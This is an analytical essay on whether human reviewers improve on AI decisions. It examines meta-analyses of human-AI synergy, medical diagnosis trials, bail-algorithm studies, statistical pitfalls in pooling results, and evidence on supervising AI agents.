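Bentegeac and colleagues describe two earlier trials in which AI alone also scored highest. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with AI, depending on how they worked with it, while the AI alone scored 90%. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to a language model scored only 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8) than doctors with conventional resources. The model alone outscored both groups by 16 points.

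The trials tested whether doctors improve on an AI's answer after someone has gathered the relevant information, and mostly they didn't. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that the written cases in the kidney trial contained selected information about a single diagnosis. In a real clinic, somebody has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and part of the record may be missing or wrong. The results therefore don't show that a hospital could remove its doctors.

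### When the reviewer changes the answer but not the score

*Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports another three-arm experiment, in which ten practitioners treated five published cases on paper. When they worked with AI, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, first gave them a complete diagnosis and treatment plan, and they could accept, change or reject each part. Experts then scored the final plans.

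| | Physicians alone | AI alone | Physicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Average score | 28.97 | 33.80 | 33.62 |
| Standard deviation | 4.94 | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| Average time | 479 seconds | 86 seconds | 163 seconds |

Physicians scored 4.65 points higher with AI than without it, but 0.18 points lower than the AI alone. More than a third of their gain came from one category, precautions for the patient. The AI's plans always got full marks in that category (4.00), while physicians working alone averaged 2.39. These physicians may have known the precautions but not written them down.

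Physician review made little difference to the plan's score. The physicians accepted 74% of the AI's recommendations, changed 24% and rejected 2%. They changed 62% of its medication recommendations, yet the average score for prescriptions rose only from 3.45 for the AI alone to 3.51 after review. Either most of the changes reflected personal preference, or the improvements and mistakes roughly cancelled out.

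The difference of 0.18 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.79), but this isn't good evidence that the two arms are equal. The test has 49 degrees of freedom, as if there were 50 separate AI plans, so it seems to have used each of the five plans ten times. Asking more physicians about the same five cases would make the average for those cases more precise, but we would still know little about a sixth case, on which the AI might fail badly and a physician might notice. The cases had also been published, so the model could have seen them in training.

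Liu and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than these numbers support. They write that collaboration improved on both physicians and AI working independently, but it scored slightly lower than the AI alone. They also credit collaboration with "superior consistency", because they swap two standard deviations in their discussion. In their results, the AI's scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.12 against 2.50 for the combination. Even the correct figures don't allow a fair comparison of consistency, since the AI's figure covers a single plan for each of five cases, while the combination's also includes differences between ten people.

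### Can the other reviews fill the gap?

Studies that measure C − A are scarce, but there are many on C − H and A − H. Rearranging the earlier equation seems to offer a way to combine them:

C − A = (C − H) + (H − A)

This is always true within one experiment, because H is the same number in both brackets. If the figures in the two brackets come from different reviews, H stands for different clinicians with different patients in each, and the sum can be badly wrong.

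The kidney trial shows how wrong an estimate can be when it combines results from separate studies. Suppose the trial had tested clinicians with and without AI, but not AI alone. Researchers would know that clinicians scored about 20 points higher with AI than without it (C − H). For the missing comparison, they might use Takita and colleagues, who found physicians about 10 points more accurate than AI. Adding the two differences would suggest that clinicians with AI beat AI alone by 30 points. In the trial, clinicians with AI scored 20 points lower than AI alone. The models in the earlier review were much weaker than GPT-5, and the cases and physicians were different too.

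An indirect comparison can work if each difference would have been about the same in the other set of studies. Analysts can make this more plausible by matching the studies on patient type, reader experience and AI version. The result is still less certain than either of its parts, because the variances add. The 95% intervals extend about 12 points either side of the average for Takita and colleagues and about 10 points for the simulated consultations. The interval for the sum of the two averages would extend about 16 points either side, even if the studies matched perfectly.

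Differing thresholds make the problem worse for medical images. Suppose one review gives AI alone a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and another gives readers with AI 80% and 90%. Both results could lie on the same ROC curve, with the readers using a higher threshold. Someone who compared only sensitivity would then wrongly conclude that the AI was better.

The difference in sensitivity between the cancer reviews doesn't measure what a radiologist adds to an AI, because the reviews covered different tasks. Pooled sensitivity was 79% for readers with AI in the review by Zhao and colleagues and 89% for AI alone in the review of pancreatic disease, with nearly the same specificity. Many of the readers in the first review were searching for small lung nodules, while the AI in the second was distinguishing two diseases in patients who had one or the other.

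One experiment, published by Anai and colleagues in 2022, appears in both reviews. It tested an AI on CT scans from 50 patients, 30 with pancreatic cancer and 20 with an autoimmune form of pancreatitis, and four radiologists read the scans with and without the AI's help. Zhao and colleagues used the radiologists' results, while Lu and colleagues used the AI's. Reviewers who took all three results from studies like this one could calculate C − A within each study and pool it directly, without new trials.

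## How far can such different studies be pooled?

Most of the medical reviews pool studies of one kind of decision, such as whether a bone is broken. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues averages results from tasks involving fake hotel reviews, birds and house prices. A hospital or benefits agency can use that average only if its own result is likely to be close to it, which may not be the case because results vary so much between studies.

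### How much do the results differ?

Besides τ², the variance of the true effects, analysts describe heterogeneity with I², the share of the variation in observed effects that comes from real differences instead of sampling error:

I² = τ² / (τ² + v)

Here v is the sampling variance of a typical effect. For synergy in the 2024 analysis, I² is 97.7%, so chance differences in who took part explain only about 2% of the variation.

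I² can be high even when the true effects are close together. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.1, I² would be about 17% if each experiment had 40 people in each arm, and 95% if each had 4,000.

To find out how far a new result might fall from the average, analysts use τ² to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which they expect the true effect in a new, similar study:

average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

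SE is the standard error of the average, and t is about 1.99 with this many experiments. For synergy, the range is −0.23 ± 1.99 × √(1.19 + 0.08²), or about −2.4 to 1.9. Vaccaro and colleagues report τ² but no prediction intervals, so the last two columns below are calculated from their figures. The last column assumes that the true effects follow a bell curve.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g | τ² | 95% prediction interval | Expected share of true effects above zero |
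|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.6 to 1.9 | 84% |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | 4.25 | −3.8 to 4.4 | 56% |
| Whichever did better alone (synergy) | −0.23 | 1.19 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |

The confidence interval for synergy, −0.39 to −0.07, lies below zero, but the prediction interval is more than 13 times as wide. The average loss is fairly well established, yet a new study would have about a 40% chance of a positive true effect. More studies would narrow the confidence interval but hardly change the prediction interval, because nearly all of its width comes from τ², the variance in true effects between studies.

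These intervals assume that the reported τ² is the total variance between effects, both within and between experiments. The supplement doesn't specify this, but the assumption is plausible because the formula for I² then gives a typical sampling variance of 0.026 to 0.030 for all four comparisons in the supplement, roughly what an experiment with 70 people in each arm would produce. If τ² covered only the variation between experiments, the prediction intervals would be even wider.

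Among the 315 effects from decision tasks scored by accuracy, synergy was positive in 44.4%, compared with the 42% expected in the table. The gain over the AI alone was positive in 52.4%, compared with an expected 56%. The observed shares cover only some of the tasks and include sampling error, but the match suggests that the model fits the middle of the distribution reasonably well.

A bell curve may describe the extremes badly. The gain over the AI alone averaged −0.53 where the AI was better and 2.20 where the human was better, so very large gains are probably more common than very large losses. A symmetric curve can't represent that difference, so the lower limit of −3.8 probably exaggerates how much harm a reviewer might do.

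An agency that knows its AI outperforms its staff can get a more relevant prediction interval from the separate analysis of the 249 effects where the AI was better. Synergy, which here means the gain over the AI alone, averaged −0.53 in that analysis, with a τ² of 1.25. The interval runs from about −2.8 to 1.7, and about a third of the true effects should be above zero. Knowing that the AI is better therefore lowers the expected result but doesn't make it more predictable.

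*AutoAnalysis* reports an I² of 93.8% for synergy with generative AI, but no τ². If its effects were about as precise as those in the 2024 analysis, τ² would be roughly 0.42 and the prediction interval would run from about −1.7 to 1.0. The two analyses would then differ almost threefold in τ², despite their similar I² values. Vaccaro and colleagues say that the heterogeneity limits what their averages imply for any particular application.

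### Does the choice of baseline create a loss?

As mentioned earlier, synergy has a downward bias, because the higher of the two solo scores is more likely to have benefited from luck.

The size of this bias can be derived from a simple case. Let X and Y be the measured scores of people alone and the AI alone. Suppose both have the same true level, and each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The larger of two numbers is their midpoint plus half the gap between them:

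max(X, Y) = (X + Y) / 2 + |X − Y| / 2

On average, the midpoint equals the true level. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of √2 × s, and the average size of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half the gap therefore averages:

½ × √(2/π) × √2 × s = s/√π ≈ 0.56s

The baseline is too high by 0.56s on average, so estimated synergy is too low by the same amount. Pooling more studies of the same size doesn't reduce this bias, because it has the same direction in all of them.

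In the 2024 analysis, the typical sampling variance of about 0.028 is for a difference between two arms. Each arm contributes about half of it, so s is about 0.12, and the bias would reach about 0.07 only if people and AI were equally good in every experiment. Even then, it would be less than a third of the size of the average, −0.23. If one side's true lead is 0.2 standard deviations, the bias falls to about 0.01. The average leads were much larger than that, so luck in who took part matters little here.

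Chance in the choice of test cases could matter more. An AI that is right 70% of the time in the long run will typically score about 12 points too high or too low on a test of 15 cases. Suppose people are also right 70% of the time, and their average score has no error. The bias is then about 0.40 times the AI's typical error, or nearly 5 points. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, that is a g of about 0.4, which is larger than the average loss. With 500 cases, the bias would be less than 1 point. It would also be smaller if the choice of cases raised or lowered both scores together. Short tests with a near tie between people and the AI could therefore have a substantial bias, but the published averages don't show how many such tests there were.

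The same luck affects the comparison between experiments where the AI did better and those where the human did. The better performer's score tends to be too high and the other's too low. Measured synergy is therefore too low in both groups, so luck can't explain the positive average of 0.46 where the human did better. Luck does exaggerate the gain over the human alone where the AI did better (0.74) and understate it where the human did better (0.40), so part of the difference between those two averages could come from sorting the experiments this way.

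Neither meta-analysis describes a correction for this bias, and Berger and colleagues kept the same baseline when they reanalysed the 2024 data. One possible correction is to use half of the cases to decide whether the human or the AI is better, and the other half to measure synergy. Luck in the first half would then not raise the baseline, though it would sometimes lead to the wrong choice, which would make synergy look slightly too high. This method requires results for individual cases, and Berger and colleagues note that few public datasets have them.

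### Missing arms, short tests and overlapping features

Only 9% of the effects in *AutoAnalysis* (171 of 1,955) come from experiments that measured the AI alone, which also makes the gain over the human alone harder to interpret. Where Vaccaro and colleagues could tell whether the human or the AI was better, people with AI outperformed people alone by a wide margin if the AI was stronger, but not if the human was (p = 0.007). The other 91% of effects in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that didn't show which was stronger, so the average gain of 0.53 applies to an unknown mixture of the two situations.

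Researchers could often fill this gap with little extra work by running the AI on the same tasks and scoring its output, but only while the same model is still available.

The weights also ignore how precisely each study measured its participants, which depends on the number of test cases. Suppose one experiment has 200 people in each arm and 15 images, while another has 20 people in each arm and 500 images. Their sampling variances are about 0.01 and 0.10, so the first would get ten times the weight of the second if all studies shared one true effect. But with a τ² of 1.19, the weights are 0.83 and 0.78. Ignoring test length therefore makes little difference to the weights in the 2024 analysis, because the heterogeneity already makes them nearly equal.

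The choice of cases has a larger effect on the heterogeneity. The sampling variance accounts for chance differences in who took part but not in which cases they saw, so the model counts differences due to the cases as real variation between studies. For example, if the choice of cases typically moves a result by 6 points and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12, it adds (6/12)², or 0.25, to τ². The prediction intervals above may therefore be somewhat too wide. Differences in the spread of participants' scores also add to the heterogeneity because they affect g.

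It is hard to tell which moderators explain the remaining variation because study features tend to occur together. Suppose synergy is always −0.6 when the AI is better than the human and 0.4 when the human is better, and nothing else affects it. If the AI is better in 90% of studies that use numerical data and 50% of those that use images, average synergy will be −0.5 for numbers and −0.1 for images. A test of data type alone would show a difference of 0.4, even though changing the data type would not affect synergy.

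In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that synergy differed by data type, at −1.08 for numerical data and 0.07 for images. They suspected that study features also interact with each other, so that an explanation might help with one type of AI but not another, but they had too few studies to check. They recorded 11 features for each effect. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 2,048 possible combinations and only 106 experiments to cover them.

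### Are disappointing studies missing?

If researchers publish successful experiments and abandon the others, a meta-analysis will overestimate the average effect. Analysts look for this publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each effect against its standard error. Precise results should lie close to the average, while imprecise ones scatter widely on both sides. If small studies with poor results are missing, one side of the plot has a gap, and effects seem larger in small studies than in big ones.

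Egger's test measures the asymmetry by fitting a line that relates effects to their standard errors. A slope near zero means that small and large studies find similar effects. A second test, the rank correlation, checks whether less precise results also tend to rank higher. Both meta-analyses found asymmetry in the gain over the human alone, but no significant asymmetry in synergy:

| Test | Gain over the human alone | Synergy |
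|---|---|---|
| Egger's test, 2024 | Slope 1.96 (0.76 to 3.16), p = 0.002 | Slope −0.67 (−2.39 to 1.04), p = 0.44 |
| Rank correlation, 2024 | 0.19, p < 0.001 | 0.05, p = 0.12 |
| Egger's test, *AutoAnalysis* | p < 0.001 | p = 0.098 |

A slope of 1.96 means that an effect with a standard error of 0.3 tends to be about 0.4 larger than one with a standard error of 0.1. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers and journals mostly care whether AI helps people, so the comparison with people alone influences what gets published. Many researchers may never consider synergy, in which case it wouldn't affect their decision to publish.

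The asymmetry has other possible explanations. Small studies may give participants more support or choose tasks where AI is especially useful. The formula for the standard error of g also includes g, so larger effects have larger standard errors. With 40 people in each arm, the standard error is about 0.22 for an effect of zero and 0.27 for an effect of 2. This alone can produce some asymmetry when most effects are positive.

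*AutoAnalysis* also used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing from the thin side of the funnel plot and adds imaginary ones to balance it. The method added none for either outcome, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this doesn't settle the question.

The average gains of 0.64 and 0.53 over people alone may therefore be too high. Extending the 2024 regression line to a standard error of zero would give a gain of very roughly 0.3, about half the published figure. Such corrections can lower an estimate too far, and Vaccaro and colleagues chose not to make one.

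They also argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain the negative average for synergy, because it should favour studies in which people and AI do well together. This is reasonable if journals prefer successes, but a finding that people made a good AI worse may also be surprising enough for journals to publish. The tests can't rule out a modest bias in either direction.

The supplement includes a funnel plot for the gain over the AI alone, but no formal test. Vaccaro and colleagues describe that plot as less symmetrical than the one for synergy, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the average of 0.30.

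### Could participants have found the right answer?

Even a complete set of studies could mislead if the experiments gave people an unfair task. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that many experiments leave out information that even an ideal participant would need. If nobody could have worked out the best decision from the information provided, researchers can't conclude that participants decided badly.

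Hullman and colleagues define a decision problem as having an uncertain state of the world, such as whether a flight will be late, and a signal about it, such as an AI's prediction. A participant chooses among possible actions, and a scoring rule gives each action a value in each state. An ideal participant starts with how common each state is, updates this using the signal, and picks the action with the highest expected score. They ask whether the experiment provides enough information to do this.

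In one example, people use an AI's predictions to decide whether to book flights. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights run late. Suppose the AI correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts a delay for one flight. If half of all flights run late, the chance of a delay is 80%, so people should follow the AI. If only one in ten runs late, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and they should book anyway. Without the base rate, people can't tell whether accepting the AI's prediction is sensible or over-reliance.

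Participants also need to know how researchers will judge them. Hullman and colleagues describe a scoring rule for the same task that penalises booking a late flight more than rejecting a punctual one. Under that rule, the best decision is to reject any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. A researcher who measured only accuracy would count many of those sensible rejections as errors.

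They applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. The framework fitted 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, 25 didn't, and four had too little detail to judge. In at least 25 of the 39, the experimenters also paid participants by one rule and analysed their answers by another. Two of the three researchers behind the test split the coding and discussed the difficult cases, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed on the rest.

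A common problem, even in studies that otherwise provided enough information, was that the AI's stated accuracy differed from its accuracy on the cases participants saw. Cabrera and colleagues' study, described earlier, had this problem too.

This criticism affects how to interpret the pooled results more than whether the calculations are right. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that access to AI raised accuracy, even if participants lacked information. The meta-analyses can still measure how people performed under the conditions researchers gave them. But people who did worse than the AI alone are not necessarily poor supervisors. The AI may have learned from thousands of past cases how common each outcome is, while participants had to guess.

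Berger and colleagues cite this argument to support their own, that the negative average may reflect the kinds of experiments researchers chose to run rather than the limit of what people and AI can achieve. They note that the 2024 meta-analysis includes some of the studies that Hullman and colleagues criticise, but the two sets overlap only partly. The finding that 10 of 39 studies were adequate in at least one condition therefore can't be applied directly to the meta-analysis.

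Many real reviewers also lack information. Poland's employment advisers, for instance, had little training or guidance on when to override the algorithm. An experiment with uninformed participants may predict what happens in such an office better than one with ideal instructions. But Hullman and colleagues warn against assuming this, because people at work have goals and experience that participants may not share.

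### A review that declined to pool

Some researchers decide that their studies are too different to average. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 studies of AI in medical imaging. Eleven compared AI alone with human readers, six compared readers with and without AI, and four made both comparisons. The reviewers would pool studies only if at least three reported the same measure for the same condition, established the right answer in comparable ways, used the same unit of analysis and had enough data for a bivariate model.

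None of the eight groups of studies qualified for pooling. The largest had five studies of AI detecting broken bones on X-rays. They differed in which product they tested, whether they covered adults or children, and whether they counted patients or images. In most, experts decided whether there was a fracture, but one used CT scans, and in that study the radiologist was more accurate than the AI (90% against 76%). Across the five studies, sensitivity ranged from 82% to 92% and specificity from 69% to 89%. An average would have combined results based on different definitions of a correct answer.

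Individual studies also show results that matter for human supervision. In a French study of 969 patients, radiologists using AI were 97.6% accurate, while two AI products alone were 92.2% and 92.7% accurate. In a German study of children's X-rays, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 83%, compared with 87% and 92% for trainee doctors who used it. The trainees missed more fractures but raised fewer false alarms, so neither arrangement was clearly better.

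The reviewers reasonably chose not to pool these 21 studies, but their search made similar ones harder to find. It returned only 216 records, partly because they limited PubMed, a large medical database, to clinical trials. They also couldn't get the full text of 23 reports. The fracture review described earlier found 17 studies to pool, although it compared doctors with and without AI.

Reviewers who don't calculate an average can still overgeneralise. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports AI only as a supervised tool, but 17 of their 21 studies didn't test both AI alone and readers using AI. Chari, Abdelmageed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, also declined to pool their six studies because the patients, AI systems, outcomes and study designs differed too much. They still summarised the results for skin lesions, sepsis,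 kidney injury and other conditions as a single range of AUC values, from 0.85 to 0.96. That range combines unlike studies, as an average would, without showing how uncertain the result is.

### The case for pooling

Without a meta-analysis, people would still draw general conclusions, probably from the few experiments they knew. The bird study alone would suggest that supervision helps, and the hotel-review study alone would suggest that it harms. Pooling makes the selection of studies explicit, so others can check it. It also lets analysts measure heterogeneity, which they need to calculate the prediction intervals that cast doubt on the averages.

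Replication strengthens the case. *AutoAnalysis* shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis and covers a different kind of AI, yet both found a gain over people alone and negative synergy. That agreement would be surprising if the earlier results had come from a few strange experiments or the weaknesses of older image classifiers. However, the same researchers ran both analyses with the same effect-size measure, similar statistical models and the same baseline for synergy, so any bias from those choices could appear in both. The replication is therefore better evidence against chance than against shared flaws in the methods.

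Vaccaro and colleagues propose commensurability criteria, which are common standards that would make future experiments easier to compare. They would cover:

- a shared set of benchmark tasks
- the minimum quality that people, AI and combinations must reach
- how researchers pay and motivate participants
- a classification of the ways people and AI work together
- which measures to report for all three arms

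They also want a public database with raw data, AI outputs and records of how people used the systems. Shared tasks would let researchers change one feature, such as whether the AI gives explanations, while keeping the others fixed. Results for individual cases would let them account for short tests and correct the bias in the baseline for synergy. Common incentives could also address part of Hullman and colleagues' criticism, provided participants know the scoring rule and have the information to act on it.

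Standard tasks might lead researchers to concentrate on a few benchmarks and learn little about other kinds of work. Berger and colleagues recommend that researchers vary features such as feedback and task structure more systematically. An agency could then look for experiments that resemble its own process, instead of relying on an average across studies of hotel reviews, birds and house prices.

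## Do the averages hold for rare errors, real workplaces and current systems?

Most experiments on human review count every mistake equally, but an organisation may keep a reviewer mainly to prevent a rare mistake that kills a patient or shuts down a payment system. A referee raised this objection to the 2024 meta-analysis in the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour. The referee expected that either the human or the AI would usually dominate on average performance, so combinations would rarely beat the better of the two. The referee argued that supervision would still be useful because people can protect against rare errors.

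At the journal editor's request, Vaccaro and colleagues addressed this point by adding a separate outcome, the gain over the human alone, which they consider suitable for high-stakes settings. They also added a paragraph on tasks such as radiology and bail, where a rare error can be extremely harmful. They write that including people in such tasks may be worthwhile even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided that people reduce the number of rare, serious errors. They suggest performance measures that account for how likely and how harmful each kind of error is.

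The first reply doesn't answer the objection, because the gain over the human alone is usually a difference in average accuracy too. The second reply answers it only for future research, since the meta-analysis doesn't pool any measure of this kind. The second reply also depends on people catching the rare errors, which the referee assumed they do.

### What if a few errors cost far more than the rest?

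In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions. An ordinary error causes a loss of 1 unit and a grave error causes a loss of 1,000. Using a reviewer adds a loss of 2,000 units, and the reviewer also introduces some ordinary errors by overriding correct outputs.

| | Ordinary errors | Grave errors | Accuracy | Total cost, including review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 190 | 10 | 98.0% | 10,190 |
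| Reviewer who catches 8 grave errors | 298 | 2 | 97.0% | 4,298 |
| Reviewer who catches none | 298 | 10 | 96.9% | 12,298 |

The first reviewer lowers accuracy by one percentage point, which would count as a loss in a meta-analysis of accuracy, but she cuts the total cost by more than half. The second reviewer has almost the same accuracy but raises the total cost above that of the AI alone.

The reviewer adds 2,108 units of cost: 2,000 for her time and 108 for the extra ordinary errors. Each grave error she catches saves 1,000 units, so she has to catch at least three of the ten to be worth keeping. If she catches eight, she is worth keeping only if a grave error costs more than about 264 units (2,108 / 8). People who accept the same data can therefore disagree about whether to keep her if they disagree about the cost of a grave error.

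Ordinary experiments can hardly show which kind of reviewer an organisation has, because short tests seldom include rare errors. Berger and colleagues found a median of 30 decisions per participant in the 2024 meta-analysis. An error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions would appear in only about 3% of tests of that length. Recruiting more participants doesn't raise that chance if they all see the same cases.

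Trials of algorithm-assisted decisions in general have the same limitation. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) reports a median of 89 decision-makers per trial and 28 decisions per person. A trial with both of those values would have about 2,500 decisions. If every case were different, we would expect two or three grave errors, some of them in the arm without AI. Trials with more people tend to have fewer decisions per person, so large trials don't necessarily solve the problem.

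An organisation could test its reviewers by planting known serious errors among their routine cases. If they caught 40 of 50, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 67% to 89%, well above the 21% needed in the example. The planted errors would have to be rare, because the laboratory studies of failing automation suggest that people check less when a system is usually right. Reviewers who meet an error every few minutes may therefore do better than they would in normal work.

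### Do judges improve on risk scores?

Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, and none from field studies. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these set-ups may not represent how people use AI in practice.

Some of the best evidence from real workplaces comes from bail decisions. In many US courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Their gain over the algorithm alone (C − A) depends entirely on those overrides.

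Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, evaluated such overrides in a US city. Outcomes are missing for detained defendants, so the researchers used a method that relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random and on some judges releasing more people than others. Lenient judges release some defendants of the kind that strict judges detain, and their cases provide evidence about how those defendants behave once released.

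Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most made choices no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg problem, since the successful judges seem better at recognising real exceptions.

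The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't show how much worse the decisions were overall, because a judge who makes bad overrides does little harm if they are rare. Still, the finding suggests that giving every judge the same freedom to override is a poor policy for accuracy. A court might do better by giving more freedom to judges with a good record, but it would need enough past cases to distinguish skill from luck.

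Ben-Michael and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about an algorithm in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the person go without paying a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a crime or commit a violent crime. A formula turns the scores and some local information into a recommendation. The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

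The interim analysis covered 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial. The judge made the recommended choice in 70% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% after seeing it. Her error rate did not improve significantly, so the recommendations brought no clear gain over the human alone (C − H).

The trial had no algorithm-alone arm, because a judge had to make the decision. The researchers instead calculated limits on how well the algorithm could have done. A simplified version uses the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the recommendation:

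- In 659 cases, the judge and the algorithm agreed, so there is no difference to measure.
- In 195 cases, the algorithm would have required cash bail but the judge gave a signature bond. The researchers could observe what these people did next.
- In 89 cases, the judge required cash bail but the algorithm would have given a signature bond. Nobody knows what these people would have done with one.

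About 5% of the cases in the trial led to a new violent crime. If the same was true of the 195, the algorithm would have been right about 10 of them and wrong about 185, leaving it 175 correct decisions behind the judge. If it was right about all 89 unknown cases, it would still be 86 behind, or 9 percentage points. If it was wrong about all of them, it would be 264 behind, or 28 points. The algorithm would therefore do worse than the judge whatever the outcomes of the unknown cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such limits further by using both arms of the trial and details of each case.

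In their actual results, the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did, whether or not she saw its recommendation. The algorithm's overall error rate for violent crime was also significantly higher. But that rate gives the same weight to requiring unnecessary bail and to releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, and most people would consider the second much worse.

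The researchers therefore compared the algorithm with the unaided judge again, giving different weights to unnecessary bail and mistaken release. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. Below that ratio, where a mistaken release is more than about three times as bad as unnecessary bail, the data don't show which is better. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from 0.01 to 100.

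The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different courts and use different methods. The Wisconsin formula was also much harsher than the judge. It might have compared better with the judge if it had required cash bail only at higher risk scores, just as a different threshold can change the results of an AI that reads scans. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model, which also required far more unnecessary bail than the judge. They gave it only the PSA's inputs and a simple prompt, and newer models are much more capable, so this is weak evidence about what current AI could do.

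An algorithm's recommendation can change a judge's behaviour without making her more accurate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for judges. A judge may, for example, find it easier to defend a release that an algorithm recommended.

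Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, concludes from the wider literature that AI has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is compatible with Albright's result if marginal cases are a small part of a judge's work. A more accurate algorithm would also do little for courts if judges rarely change their decisions in response to it.

### What happens when others can see how often people follow the AI?

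In most laboratory experiments, nobody who can affect a participant's career sees how often she accepts the AI's answers, but at work a manager may be able to. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether this visibility changes how people use AI.

In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20, based partly on a rating from a human-resources specialist. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen group, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the ratings were supposed to reflect how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with AI.

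| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

For every 100 images, workers whose reliance was visible switched about four fewer times and made nearly three more mistakes. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also didn't become better at choosing when to switch. A third group knew that the specialist had been assured of their good record on Upwork, but this didn't remove the effect.

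Almog's evidence suggests that workers feared looking unsure of their judgment. Workers could choose which quality to emphasise in public feedback about their work, and they were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their judgment if the feedback would also reveal their use of AI. Their fear may have been justified, since returning workers who rated one another penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on their partner's accuracy.

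The experiment compares two groups of people working with AI, so it doesn't measure whether they improved on the AI alone. It shows that the same people and the same AI can perform differently depending on who is watching. Almog argues that the effect may be larger in ordinary workplaces, where employers judge people on less precise criteria. It could be smaller where colleagues see AI use as normal.

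Scrutiny can also push people towards an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Judges risk bad publicity if someone they release against the algorithm's advice commits a crime, and freelancers risk looking dispensable if they copy an AI. People in both studies seem to have responded to the risk of being blamed by observers, and neither group made better decisions.

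When organisations monitor override rates to make sure reviewers aren't just approving everything, reviewers who know about the monitoring may override some correct outputs to look independent. Checking a sample of overrides to see whether they were right would give them less reason to do so.

### Do the findings apply to AI agents?

An AI agent carries out a series of actions, such as searching files, running code and sending messages, with little or no human input between them. No meta-analysis appears to compare agents that need human approval with agents that act without it.

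The existing averages are a poor guide to how well people supervise current agents. Berger and colleagues report that only two of the 370 effects in the 2024 meta-analysis come from systems that acted unless a person vetoed the action. None come from participants who had to do several tasks at once, as someone supervising a group of agents might. The trivia tournaments in which players could mute an agent are closer to this kind of supervision, but players who answered wrongly lost only points, while an agent that deletes the wrong database may cause irreversible damage.

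Some figures come from the developers. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

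These figures are self-reported, and they don't measure the gain over the AI alone, since some of the tasks might have succeeded without intervention. They also cover only successful tasks, so they leave out any that failed despite human help or because of it. They suggest that many of OpenAI's successes on tasks of this length came from people and agents working together.

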